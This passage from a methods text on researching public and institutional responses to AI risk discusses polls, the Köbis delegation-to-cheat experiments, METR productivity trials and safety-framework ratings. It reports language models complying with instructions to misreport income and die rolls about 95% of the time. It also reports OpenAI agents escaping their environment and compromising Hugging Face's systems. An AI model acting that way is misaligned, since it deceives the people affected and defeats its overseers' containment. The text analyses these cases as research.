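Some of the national null results may reflect low statistical power. Indian respondents, for example, showed no significant preference between governments and firms. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 2,060 people in India, but people with little education were so underrepresented that some received a weight of 17. By the design-effect formula from the section on polls, the sample is about as informative as 310 equally weighted people. Without the weights, the Indian preference for governments becomes significant.

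Preregistration is useful here because it makes failed predictions visible. Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left would favour government regulation more than people on the right, but found no such difference. They also labelled three analyses as exploratory, including a comparison of elites with everyone else.

The experiment supports the claim that the purpose of regulation matters more to respondents than who regulates or at what level. It can't show how much they would give up for safety, because no proposal listed any drawbacks. Adding a drawback as a fourth feature, such as higher prices or later access to new medicines, would test this. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation, doesn't match what citizens want. The results support this conclusion on the purpose of regulation, since Americans were among those who most preferred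 safety, but Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

### Cheating through a machine

Participants in these experiments lost nothing whichever way they answered. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people a financial reason to lie. In their first experiment, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods of instructing a simple program to report them.

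| How participants reported | Number of people | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 152 | 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each roll | 142 | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | 150 | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. People have to spell out the lie when they tell a program to report every roll of one as a six, but they can leave the details to the machine when they turn a dial towards profit.

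The percentages exaggerate the differences somewhat. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would be counted as honest 14% of the time. Choosing at random among the three training datasets would give 33%. Part of the fall in honesty may therefore come from how many dishonest options each method offered. This can't fully explain the fall, because Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern in the totals that participants or their programs reported, and still found it after changing the dial's labels. But the 15% does not measure the share of people who are honest.

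In the second experiment, 596 of the 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and the rest had to report the rolls themselves. The percentages were very similar to those in the first experiment, but for the delegation methods they cover only the half or so who chose to delegate. This is no longer a purely randomised comparison, since people who want to cheat may be keener to delegate. About half delegated whichever method they had, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that the vaguer methods would attract more people.

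These two experiments show an effect of vague instructions, but not necessarily of AI, because participants could not set a dial for a human assistant. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear difference between the two. In the fourth, 695 people reported income on which they owed a 35% tax to the Red Cross, and they asked machines to declare 82.9% of it and humans 85.0%. Whether the delegate was a machine or a human therefore made little difference to what people requested. *Hiding Behind Machines* describes a stricter test of this difference. The researchers randomly assigned participants a human or machine delegate, told them which they had, and programmed the machine to perform exactly as well as the people in the room.

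Machines complied with instructions to lie more often than people did. When told to lie as much as possible, human agents complied about 25 to 40% of the time, although they earned more by following instructions. Four language models complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. These results are for 55 and 76 instructions respectively, so they show a large gap but not its exact size. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message.

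Delegation doesn't make people behave worse in every respect. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous towards someone who had chosen to let a language model decide as towards someone for whom the model had taken over at random (0.53 and 0.55 on an index). This limits Köbis and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't contradict it, because the experiment measured how people respond to others' delegation rather than what they ask a machine to do.

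### Guessed aims, fading effects and real behaviour

Participants who guess what a researcher expects may try to give that answer. Hou and colleagues' readers were unlikely to guess that the study was about wording, because each saw only one version. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants who read five headlines about extinction and then rated its risk could guess the purpose much more easily, so part of the quarter-point effect may reflect a wish to give the expected answer. Asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about helps. A stronger remedy is to present the reading and the questions as two unrelated surveys, though researchers then have to justify the deception.

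Paying people for their choices gives them a reason to do what they want instead of what they think the researcher wants, but it doesn't remove the researcher's influence. A dial with a setting called "maximize profit" suggests that the researchers consider that choice acceptable. In the third study, participants also watched videos of honest reporting, partial cheating and full cheating before they wrote their instructions, so some may have concluded that cheating was allowed.

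The experiments on messages measured people's opinions in the same session in which they read the messages. To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers must question the same people again weeks later. If half the effect remains, they need four times as many people to detect it, plus enough to replace those who drop out. A single session can also miss effects that build up over time. Hou and colleagues point out that a change too small to detect after three articles could matter when people see human-like descriptions of AI every day.

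A change in stated attitudes doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. Of the experiments here, those by Köbis and colleagues come closest to real behaviour, but participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating in the die-roll task and faced no punishment. Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which lying about die rolls predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. Those studies are good support for the task when people report their own rolls, but no one has tested whether someone who turns a dial towards profit would also let an AI agent mislead customers. The debates that Irving and Askell proposed avoid part of this difficulty, since researchers can check whether a judge chose the right answer.

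### When the AI systems are replaced

Köbis and colleagues ran their main comparison of language models in January 2025, on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Companies have since replaced all four with newer models. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) finds that language models become more honest when they reason before answering, and more so the longer they reason. Current models often do this, so they may refuse more requests to cheat. But newer models don't necessarily refuse more, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to reminders about honesty. The 95% compliance rate was measured in early 2025, and a new test is needed before applying it to today's models.

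The usual reply is that the psychological mechanism stays the same when the models change. This reply is strong for the effect of vague instructions, because the first two experiments used simple algorithms that new language models don't make obsolete. Similar behaviour also predates AI agents. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment with human delegates in which people tended to choose those who would give away the least money. But the same paper found that delegating to machines made people more cooperative in one game about a shared risk, so the mechanism does not work the same way everywhere.

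Human behaviour may also change with the technology. *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) argues that the tools people use to make decisions shape their values and norms, so these are not fixed baselines. Someone who delegates to AI every day may come to feel fully responsible for what it does, or hardly responsible at all.

Replication can separate these possibilities. Researchers could give current models the instructions that people wrote for the original study, so that any change in compliance must come from the models. They could then use the original procedure to collect instructions from new participants and give those instructions to Llama 3.3, which anyone can still run because Meta released its weights. Any change in compliance in this second test must come from the people writing the instructions.

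A further experiment could test whether people cheat more with the dial because they don't have to spell out the lie. Half of the participants would have to see and confirm exactly what the program is going to report before it reports anything. If the explanation is right, this step should make many of them honest, whatever system does the reporting. By Lehr's rule, fewer than 40 people per group would be enough to detect a rise in honesty from 15% to 45%.

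## Measuring responses to real events and in real workplaces

In a field study, researchers measure how people respond to something that happens outside the study, such as a public warning, a new model or a new tool at work. The event and the stakes are real, so external validity is less of a problem than in a laboratory experiment. But researchers usually cannot control who is exposed to the event, when it happens or what else happens at the same time. A field study also has to measure a change, so it needs at least two measurements or two groups, unlike an ordinary survey, which describes opinion at one moment.

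### Fresh samples, panels and comparison groups

In a repeated cross-section, a pollster puts the same question to a new sample each time. In a panel, the pollster goes back to the same people. A panel usually measures change more precisely, because people who were gloomier than average in the first round tend to be gloomier in the second as well, and this cancels out when the analyst compares each person's two answers. For two rounds of n people each, the margin is:

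margin for a change = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)(1 − r) / n)

Here p is the share giving the answer and r is the correlation between the same people's answers in the two rounds. For fresh samples, r is 0. If r is 0.5, a panel of 700 people is as precise as two fresh samples of 1,400 people each.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in the spring and summer of 2026 and calculated the change in their opposition to local data centres in two ways. Treating the two waves as separate samples gives a rise of 11.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 16.6. Comparing each person's two answers gives a rise of 12.5 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 16.1, which is about a quarter narrower. Separate samples would have to be nearly twice as large to produce an interval that narrow.

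A panel also shows which people changed their answers. Between Annenberg's two waves, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country rose from 46% to 54% among people who had not used AI in the past month, and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users. Both changes are small enough to be chance. Even if they were real, they would not prove that anyone had changed their mind, because the number of non-users grew from 195 to 253 and the number of heavy users fell from 546 to 483. Sceptics who stopped using AI between the waves would produce both changes by moving from one group to the other. To avoid this, an analyst can group panel members by how much they used AI in the first wave.

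Some people drop out of panels, though Annenberg kept 93%. Being interviewed about AI in March may also make people pay more attention to AI news afterwards. Measuring that effect requires interviewing a fresh sample alongside the panel, but only 79 of the 1,320 people in Annenberg's summer wave were new.

Neither design separates the effect of an event from everything else that happened between the two rounds. For that, researchers need a comparison group, made up of people the event did not reach:

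effect = change in the exposed group − change in the comparison group

Suppose concern rises from 50% to 58% among people who heard a warning, and from 46% to 51% among people who didn't. The estimated effect is 3 points, provided that both groups would have changed equally without the warning. Including the comparison group also makes the estimate less precise. With four separate samples of 1,400, the margin of error for the effect is 5.2 points.

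### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Two days before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) describes further support from senior figures in the field.

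According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 69% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. But to find out whether these warnings changed opinion, researchers need a poll question asked in the same words before and after them. The table shows the closest available comparisons.

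| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | −2 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) | +3 |
| YouGov: concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September) | +19 |
| The same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September) | −1 |

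Quinnipiac's March poll of about 1,400 people had a margin of error of 3.3 points after weighting, compared with 2.6 points for a simple random sample of that size. If September's margin was also 3.3 points, the margin for the difference between the two polls is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or 4.7 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. Quinnipiac rightly described the result as "little changed".

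The Reuters/Ipsos result is no clearer. Its September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the margin for the change since August is about 4.2 points if August's poll was similar. The headline's "new high" is also weak evidence of a rise. Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, and if they asked it every month and opinion never changed, the seventh reading would still have a one-in-seven chance of being the highest. The rise could be real, but by Lehr's rule each poll would need about 4,400 people to detect a 3-point change reliably, and more if the responses were weighted.

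Among liberals, the rise in YouGov's series is much too large to be chance, but the earlier figure dates from 2023, so the comparison covers three years of news about AI as well as the warnings. The group of people who call themselves liberals may also have changed. YouGov's question gives some idea of what happened after an earlier warning. In April 2023, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found 46% of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race. In May, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. In November, YouGov repeated the question and found 43% concerned. The fall is close to the margin of error, and concern might have fallen further without the statement, but there is no sign that the statement left the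 public more worried six months later.

The repeated questions also matched the warnings poorly. Coxon and Hubinger warned about extinction, while Quinnipiac's repeated question was about daily life. Someone they convinced could still think that AI was doing more good than harm in their own life. Quinnipiac's September question about human survival would have been a much better test, but the release gives no earlier figure to compare.

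Using a similar figure from another pollster can mislead a researcher who has no good earlier one. TechRadar reported a YouGov poll from May in which 71% thought AI was developing too quickly, while Ortutay and Sanders reported 64% from AP-NORC's September poll. Differences between the pollsters could easily account for the gap, which taken at face value would mean that the warnings had reassured people.

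### What else could have changed opinion

Opinion was already changing before the warnings. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) trend data, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, a drop equal to most of that increase. Gallup found a similar rise in the share saying AI does more harm than good, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026.

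The estimated effect of the warnings therefore depends on what would have happened without them. If we assume the share would have stayed at its March level, the estimated effect is a drop of 2 points. If we assume it would have kept rising by a point a month, to about 61% in September, the estimated effect is a drop of 8 points. The first assumption is more plausible, because Annenberg found no further rise between the spring and the summer. But no poll can show what would have happened without the warnings, and an analyst who wanted a dramatic result could choose the second assumption.

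Other events in the same weeks could also have affected opinion:

- In August, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.
- OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its leaders spoke of the arrival of artificial general intelligence.
- On the day of Coxon's announcement, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.
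- That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.
- Candidates in the November midterm elections were arguing about data centres.

Some of these events would probably have made people more worried, while others would have made them less worried. These opposite effects may therefore have cancelled out in a total that hardly changed.

More frequent polling would narrow the list. Annenberg split its summer sample into two parts of about 650 people and interviewed one from 16 to 28 June and the other from 7 to 19 July. If a warning had appeared on 1 July, Annenberg could have compared two samples, drawn in the same way, from just before and just after it. The margin of error for the difference would have been 7 points, so samples this small can reveal only a large change. Even weekly samples could not separate the effect of Coxon's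 announcement from that of the mathematical proof revealed on the same day.

A comparison group might help with that. The 31% who had not followed the news about AI companies could serve as one, but they probably differ from the rest in their interest in politics and technology. Researchers could do better with a panel that had already answered the same questions in the summer. They would repeat the questions in September, ask which news people had seen, and compare how much each group's answers had changed. Fixed differences between the groups would then cancel out, though people who follow the news might still have changed faster for other reasons.

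### A book talk at Harvard

Other news is unlikely to explain a change of opinion over a single evening. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

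Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered before and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 people. With each range counted as its midpoint, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 did not change. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if people had been equally likely to move up or down.

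The abstract reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the shift look three times as large as the 6.4-point rise in the mean. The median could take only seven values, and it moved up one step when slightly more than half the answers were above 60%.

The audience chose to attend a talk on why AI will kill everyone, so they were not typical of the public. Their mean estimate was already about three times that of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues (50.5% against 16.2%), although the assumption of unimpeded development may explain part of this gap. The result therefore can't show how the public would respond to the same talk. It also may not hold for the whole audience. If the roughly 90 attendees outside the matched sample did not change their minds, the average shift among all attendees was about 3 points.

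There was also no control group, so as with Hou and colleagues' readers, answers could have changed between the two questionnaires for reasons unrelated to the argument. Some attendees may have thought harder the second time, and others may have felt that a higher number was expected after the talk. Anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares note that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which they take as evidence that beliefs really changed. But a persuasive speaker or an enthusiastic crowd could also raise both estimates and confidence.

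The most interesting finding is that newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. But attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, and those persuaded by new arguments may have concluded that they had known little before. Asking about familiarity in the first questionnaire would have ruled this out.

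About a third of the matched attendees gave a higher estimate at the end of the evening than at the beginning. The second questionnaire came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Kestin and Soares conclude that such an event "can meaningfully shift risk perceptions", but calling the shift meaningful requires evidence that it lasts or affects what people do. For a popular talk, organisers could allocate seats by lottery and send the same questionnaire to winners and losers a month later. This would provide a randomised control group and a test of persistence, though the result would still apply only to people who wanted to attend.

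### The dates of fieldwork

A study's publication date can mislead readers about which events its respondents knew of. Suppose most young mathematicians in a survey report that their chance of staying in academic mathematics has fallen over the previous couple of months. Suppose also that an AI company released hundreds of new mathematical results three weeks before the survey was published. A reader would naturally assume that the mathematicians were reacting to this release, even if they had answered the survey before it.

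If almost all the respondents answered before the release, their pessimism must have had earlier causes, and the survey can't measure the release's effect. The few who answered afterwards would be too small a group to compare with the rest, and people who reply late often differ from those who reply early. The survey could still serve as the first round of a panel if the team asks the same people again.

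Such a survey also asks respondents to judge how their prospects have changed, which is quicker than interviewing them twice but depends on memory. A doctoral student who is gloomy today may remember having been more hopeful in July than she was. Asking her in July and again in October to estimate her chances would avoid this. Only later employment records can show whether she is right about her prospects.

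### Believed and measured speed at work

Studies of AI in the workplace often rely on what employees report. In a spring survey by YouGov (2026), a third of employed Americans reported using AI at work at least once a week. Employees can probably estimate how often they use AI fairly well, and an employer could check their answers against software logs. Judging how much time AI saves is much harder, because that depends on how long the same task would have taken without it.

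METR tested such judgements in a randomised trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used an AI code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

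| | Time needed with AI, compared with working without it |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the study | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it took 80. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is about 2% to 39%, so its size is quite uncertain, but even the lower end is far from the 20% saving the developers believed in. They made this mistake after months of using AI on their own projects. Perhaps working with AI takes less effort, and people mistake less effort for less time.

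The trial shows that a field study can use random assignment. METR randomized tasks rather than people, so each developer worked both with and without AI, and differences in skill between developers could not bias the comparison. But the 16 developers were a narrow group working on code they knew extremely well, and the measured slowdown applies to early 2025, with tools that are now far out of date.

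*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes METR's next study, a larger trial that began in August 2025. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers needed an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considered both estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The missing tasks were presumably those on which AI helped most, and random assignment could not correct for their absence because it covered only the tasks that developers submitted.

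METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime, which made timing difficult. METR still thought, partly from talking to participants, that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

Even if AI now saves developers a lot of time, the gap between belief and measurement in the first trial is a reason to check self-reports. People who report a 50% saving may be right that AI saves them time but wrong about how much. This matters for research on existential risk because forecasts of how soon AI could automate AI research rely partly on how much researchers at frontier AI companies think it already speeds up their work. The companies could test those beliefs by giving randomly chosen teams access to a new model for a few weeks and comparing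 how much work teams finish with and without it. Randomizing by team rather than by task would prevent employees from holding back individual tasks, and it would remove the need to measure the time they spend supervising several agents at once. But a company has few teams and their output varies widely, so such a trial would detect only a large effect.

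## Studying how companies and governments decide about AI

If a frontier AI company ran such a trial, outsiders would learn the result only if the company published it. The same applies to most decisions about AI. Executives decide in private whether a model is safe enough to release, and officials discuss whether to intervene in meetings whose minutes may stay secret for decades. Getting access is therefore the main obstacle to studying these decisions, and the access researchers get largely determines which questions they can answer.

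Public documents are the easiest to get. Safety policies, reports on new models, court filings and testimony to legislators show what an organisation has committed itself to and when, but seldom the arguments that preceded those commitments. Interviews can recover some of those arguments, though people remember selectively and may hold things back because of their employers. Leaked documents and anonymous accounts can reveal what an organisation wanted to hide, but the source chooses what to pass on and may have taken a side in the dispute. Observation from inside is the only method that records how people argue before they know how a decision will turn out. It is also the hardest to arrange, since it requires the permission of the people under study, and it usually covers a single organisation.

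Governments are easier to study than companies in the long run because their archives eventually open. A company's internal records mostly become public through lawsuits or an official inquiry after a disaster, and the best-known theories of how organisations handle danger depend heavily on such inquiries.

### Theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor was too full and cut the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems where small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw (interactive complexity) and where one step follows another too quickly for people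 to intervene (tight coupling). Extra safety devices may not help, since they add more parts that can interact.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. They spent time aboard American aircraft carriers, where junior sailors can stop a landing if they see a problem, decisions pass to whoever knows most about it, and crews train constantly. According to their theory of high-reliability organisations, such habits can keep even complex, tightly coupled systems safe. But they chose organisations with good records, so they couldn't show that organisations with bad records lack these habits. The lessons may also be hard to apply to AI companies, which train each frontier model only once, whereas carrier crews practise the same landing thousands of times.

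In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used records on American nuclear weapons to test the two theories against each other. He found a long series of near misses, some of which safety measures had helped to cause, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better. No weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, though, which seems to favour the Berkeley group.

Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that sealed the joints of a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Hot gas was never supposed to damage these rings, but from 1981 some boosters came back with eroded rings. Each time, engineers at NASA and the manufacturer analysed the damage, found a safety margin and accepted the risk, and that judgement became the starting point for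 the next decision. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had initially suspected that they broke them under pressure. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept what it once considered a warning, without anyone deciding to lower the standard. She could reconstruct this process because official investigators had collected more than 100,000 pages of documents.

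A theory is useful in an AI company only if some finding there could count against it.

| Theory | What to look for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Failures that combine and spread before staff understand them | Staff regularly catch such failures early |
| High-reliability organisations | Junior staff who can stop a training run, and have done so | Staff with this power still ignore clear warnings |
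| Normalisation of deviance | Limits that loosen each time a model crosses them | The company keeps the original limit at a real cost |

OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to Fortune (2026). It then paused new model training for two weeks, added monitoring and better isolated its testing environments. Perrow's followers would probably cite the week's delay as support for their view, while the Berkeley group would cite the pause. Testing Vaughan's theory would require records from before the incident, to see whether staff had noticed smaller escapes and come to regard them as normal.

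### Rating safety frameworks

Companies publish some of their limits in advance. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they find and control catastrophic risks from their models. Twelve have done so. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve in December 2025 on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score was 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. They published quotations and reasoning for every score, so a reader who disagrees can point to the exact passage.

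One criterion is whether a company will pause development if it can't make its safeguards good enough. For OpenAI, the raters quoted an instruction to "halt further development" until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Critical is the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. In cybersecurity, it covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

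The raters objected that the quoted passage requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards but not to show that they work. The halt also begins only once a model has reached the Critical level, so a critically dangerous model could exist before anyone detected it. They also found no explanation of when the company would halt deployment. They gave OpenAI 50%, the score for a criterion that a company has "moderately addressed" but with important gaps.

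Another rater could reasonably have chosen 25% or 75%. xAI also got 50% on this item, for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", although under the scoring rules "may" earns less credit than a firm commitment. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and a second scored the other. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team discussed its disagreements until few remained. That probably made the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show how often two people would independently agree. Having two people separately score a hundred items before any discussion would measure this.

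Small disagreements about scores can affect the ranking. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The item on halting makes up at most 5% of the total, so raising OpenAI's score on it from 50% to 75% would add up to 1.25 points, about enough to close the gap. The choice of weights matters more. The four groups of criteria count equally, and Anthropic leads only because of governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. OpenAI averages 33% on the other three, against Anthropic's 29%. The median company's score of 18% is a much safer finding, because no plausible rescoring would make it high. But the scores compare companies with an ideal borrowed from older industries, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only 54%.

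Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker. Google DeepMind wrote in its earlier framework that it "will" update its safety arguments through further testing, but in the later version that it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. xAI published a draft with specific capability thresholds, released a model in July 2025 that exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds, and in August published a final version without them. Vaughan's theory would predict this, but xAI may simply have decided that the thresholds were a poor measure of danger. Researchers would need internal records to tell which explanation is right. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, after the rating, but explained why at length, so outsiders could at least judge its reasons.

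### What companies promise and what they do

OpenAI's promise to halt nearly took effect in August 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not halt the model's development but introduced stricter security controls so that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that did not meet these controls. Later that month, it also paused its largest planned training run of a certain type, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It released Astra in September.

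Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends partly on whether a model that "may" be Critical counts as Critical. If it does, the company had to stop until it had specified the right safeguards. But it could have specified them on the same day and carried on, since the framework doesn't require proof that they work. The raters had identified this gap eight months earlier. Their score was a good guide to where the framework's wording would be open to dispute, but it couldn't be used to predict what OpenAI would do, and the company's pauses went further than a sceptic would have expected from the wording.

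A company's conduct can fall short of its written policy or exceed it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report it had promised. Another company may take precautions that it never writes down. Researchers who want to measure conduct should therefore code events as well as texts. Each time a model approaches a limit, they would record what the policy required, what the company did and when. They would also need to archive every version of the policy. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws, and by August it was rewriting the first, so a score from December 2025 no longer describes its commitments.

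### What managers know about their staff

An organisation's written policy can also differ from what its employees do. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 managers and executives at 27 Australian energy, water and communications operators about "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without the organisation's approval. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 operators reported such use. One estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" were involved, and another admitted to preparing a technical report with unapproved AI tools.

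The second statement is better evidence than the first, because a manager who admits to breaking a rule is describing something he did himself and has reason to conceal. The estimate of 80 or 90% is a guess about something employees do out of sight, often on their own devices at home. The study therefore shows that managers in regulated industries widely believe the practice is common, but not how common it is. The one operator with no observed use attributed this to blocking unapproved tools early on. The blocking may have prevented use, or it may have moved it to personal phones, where nobody could observe it.

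Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no evidence of AI agents or of use in safety-critical systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because they recruited senior people through professional networks and acknowledge that the study may underrepresent what happens on the front line. Four of the interviews also had more than one participant, and employees may be less frank in front of a colleague. The researchers argue that logs and surveys alone cannot meaningfully capture the practice. They are right that a log won't explain why an engineer ignores a policy. But to find out how many engineers do, an anonymous employee survey combined with counts of visits to AI websites from company networks would work much better than interviews.

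Their explanation, which they call "assurance erosion", resembles Vaughan's. The practice continues because nothing has gone badly wrong, while the records an investigator would need after an accident become less complete. But NASA's engineers documented each deviation and formally accepted it, whereas much shadow AI is hidden from the people who would have to accept it. Vaughan's theory best fits the operators whose managers know about the practice and tolerate it.

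### A survey of national security professionals

Serving officials are harder to interview about AI than water company executives, so researchers often have to use surveys instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey in which national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals, answered 70 questions. Forty per cent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. Sixty-one per cent put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI. If the same people answered both questions about the same kind of catastrophe, at least 21% of respondents would not accept a risk as high as 5%.

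The announcement gives neither the total number of respondents nor the response rate, so nobody can calculate a margin of error or the worst-case limits used earlier for surveys of AI researchers. The subgroup figures suggest that some people skipped questions. Twenty-five experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons answered a set of specialist questions. If all 25 had answered every question, each percentage would be a multiple of four. The announcement reports 64, 52 and 12%, which are multiples of four, but also 70 and 41%, which are not.

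Another odd result is that more than a third of respondents rated the lack of international norms for military AI "extremely concerning", but no respondent gave any other risk that rating. This would be very surprising if people had rated each risk separately. Perhaps they could give the top rating only once, or there is an error in the data or the summary. The exact wording of the question would show which. The title also calls for caution, because it comes from one respondent's written comment that safety would "continue to occupy a back seat".

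The campaign group Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute was a partner. The sponsor's interest is a limitation, but a more serious one is that the survey measures opinions rather than decisions. Retired generals can speak freely but may not know what their successors are planning, while serving officials know more but have less freedom to act on their own views. Separate results for the two groups would be more informative than a combined percentage. The survey still gives some insight into how governments work, because it found agreement that a researcher relying on speeches and testimony would have missed. The institute observes that respondents strongly favoured mandatory regulation when they answered anonymously, but that this has not led to broad public calls for it.

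### Ethnography of the AI safety community

Ethnographers observe what people do and how they talk outside interviews. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. They looked at online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that these activities reinforce one another. The same community recruits people, gives them problems to work on and rewards their answers. This helps explain how safety specialists could come to hold such different views from other AI researchers, a difference the surveys showed without revealing its cause.

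Research on how people came to believe that AI could cause extinction can't show that the belief is false, though critics of AI safety sometimes use it as evidence that the fear is merely a product of the community. Newcomers to every field learn what to worry about from the people already in it. But if a hundred people learned the same arguments in the same place, their agreement should count for less than if they had reached the same view independently.

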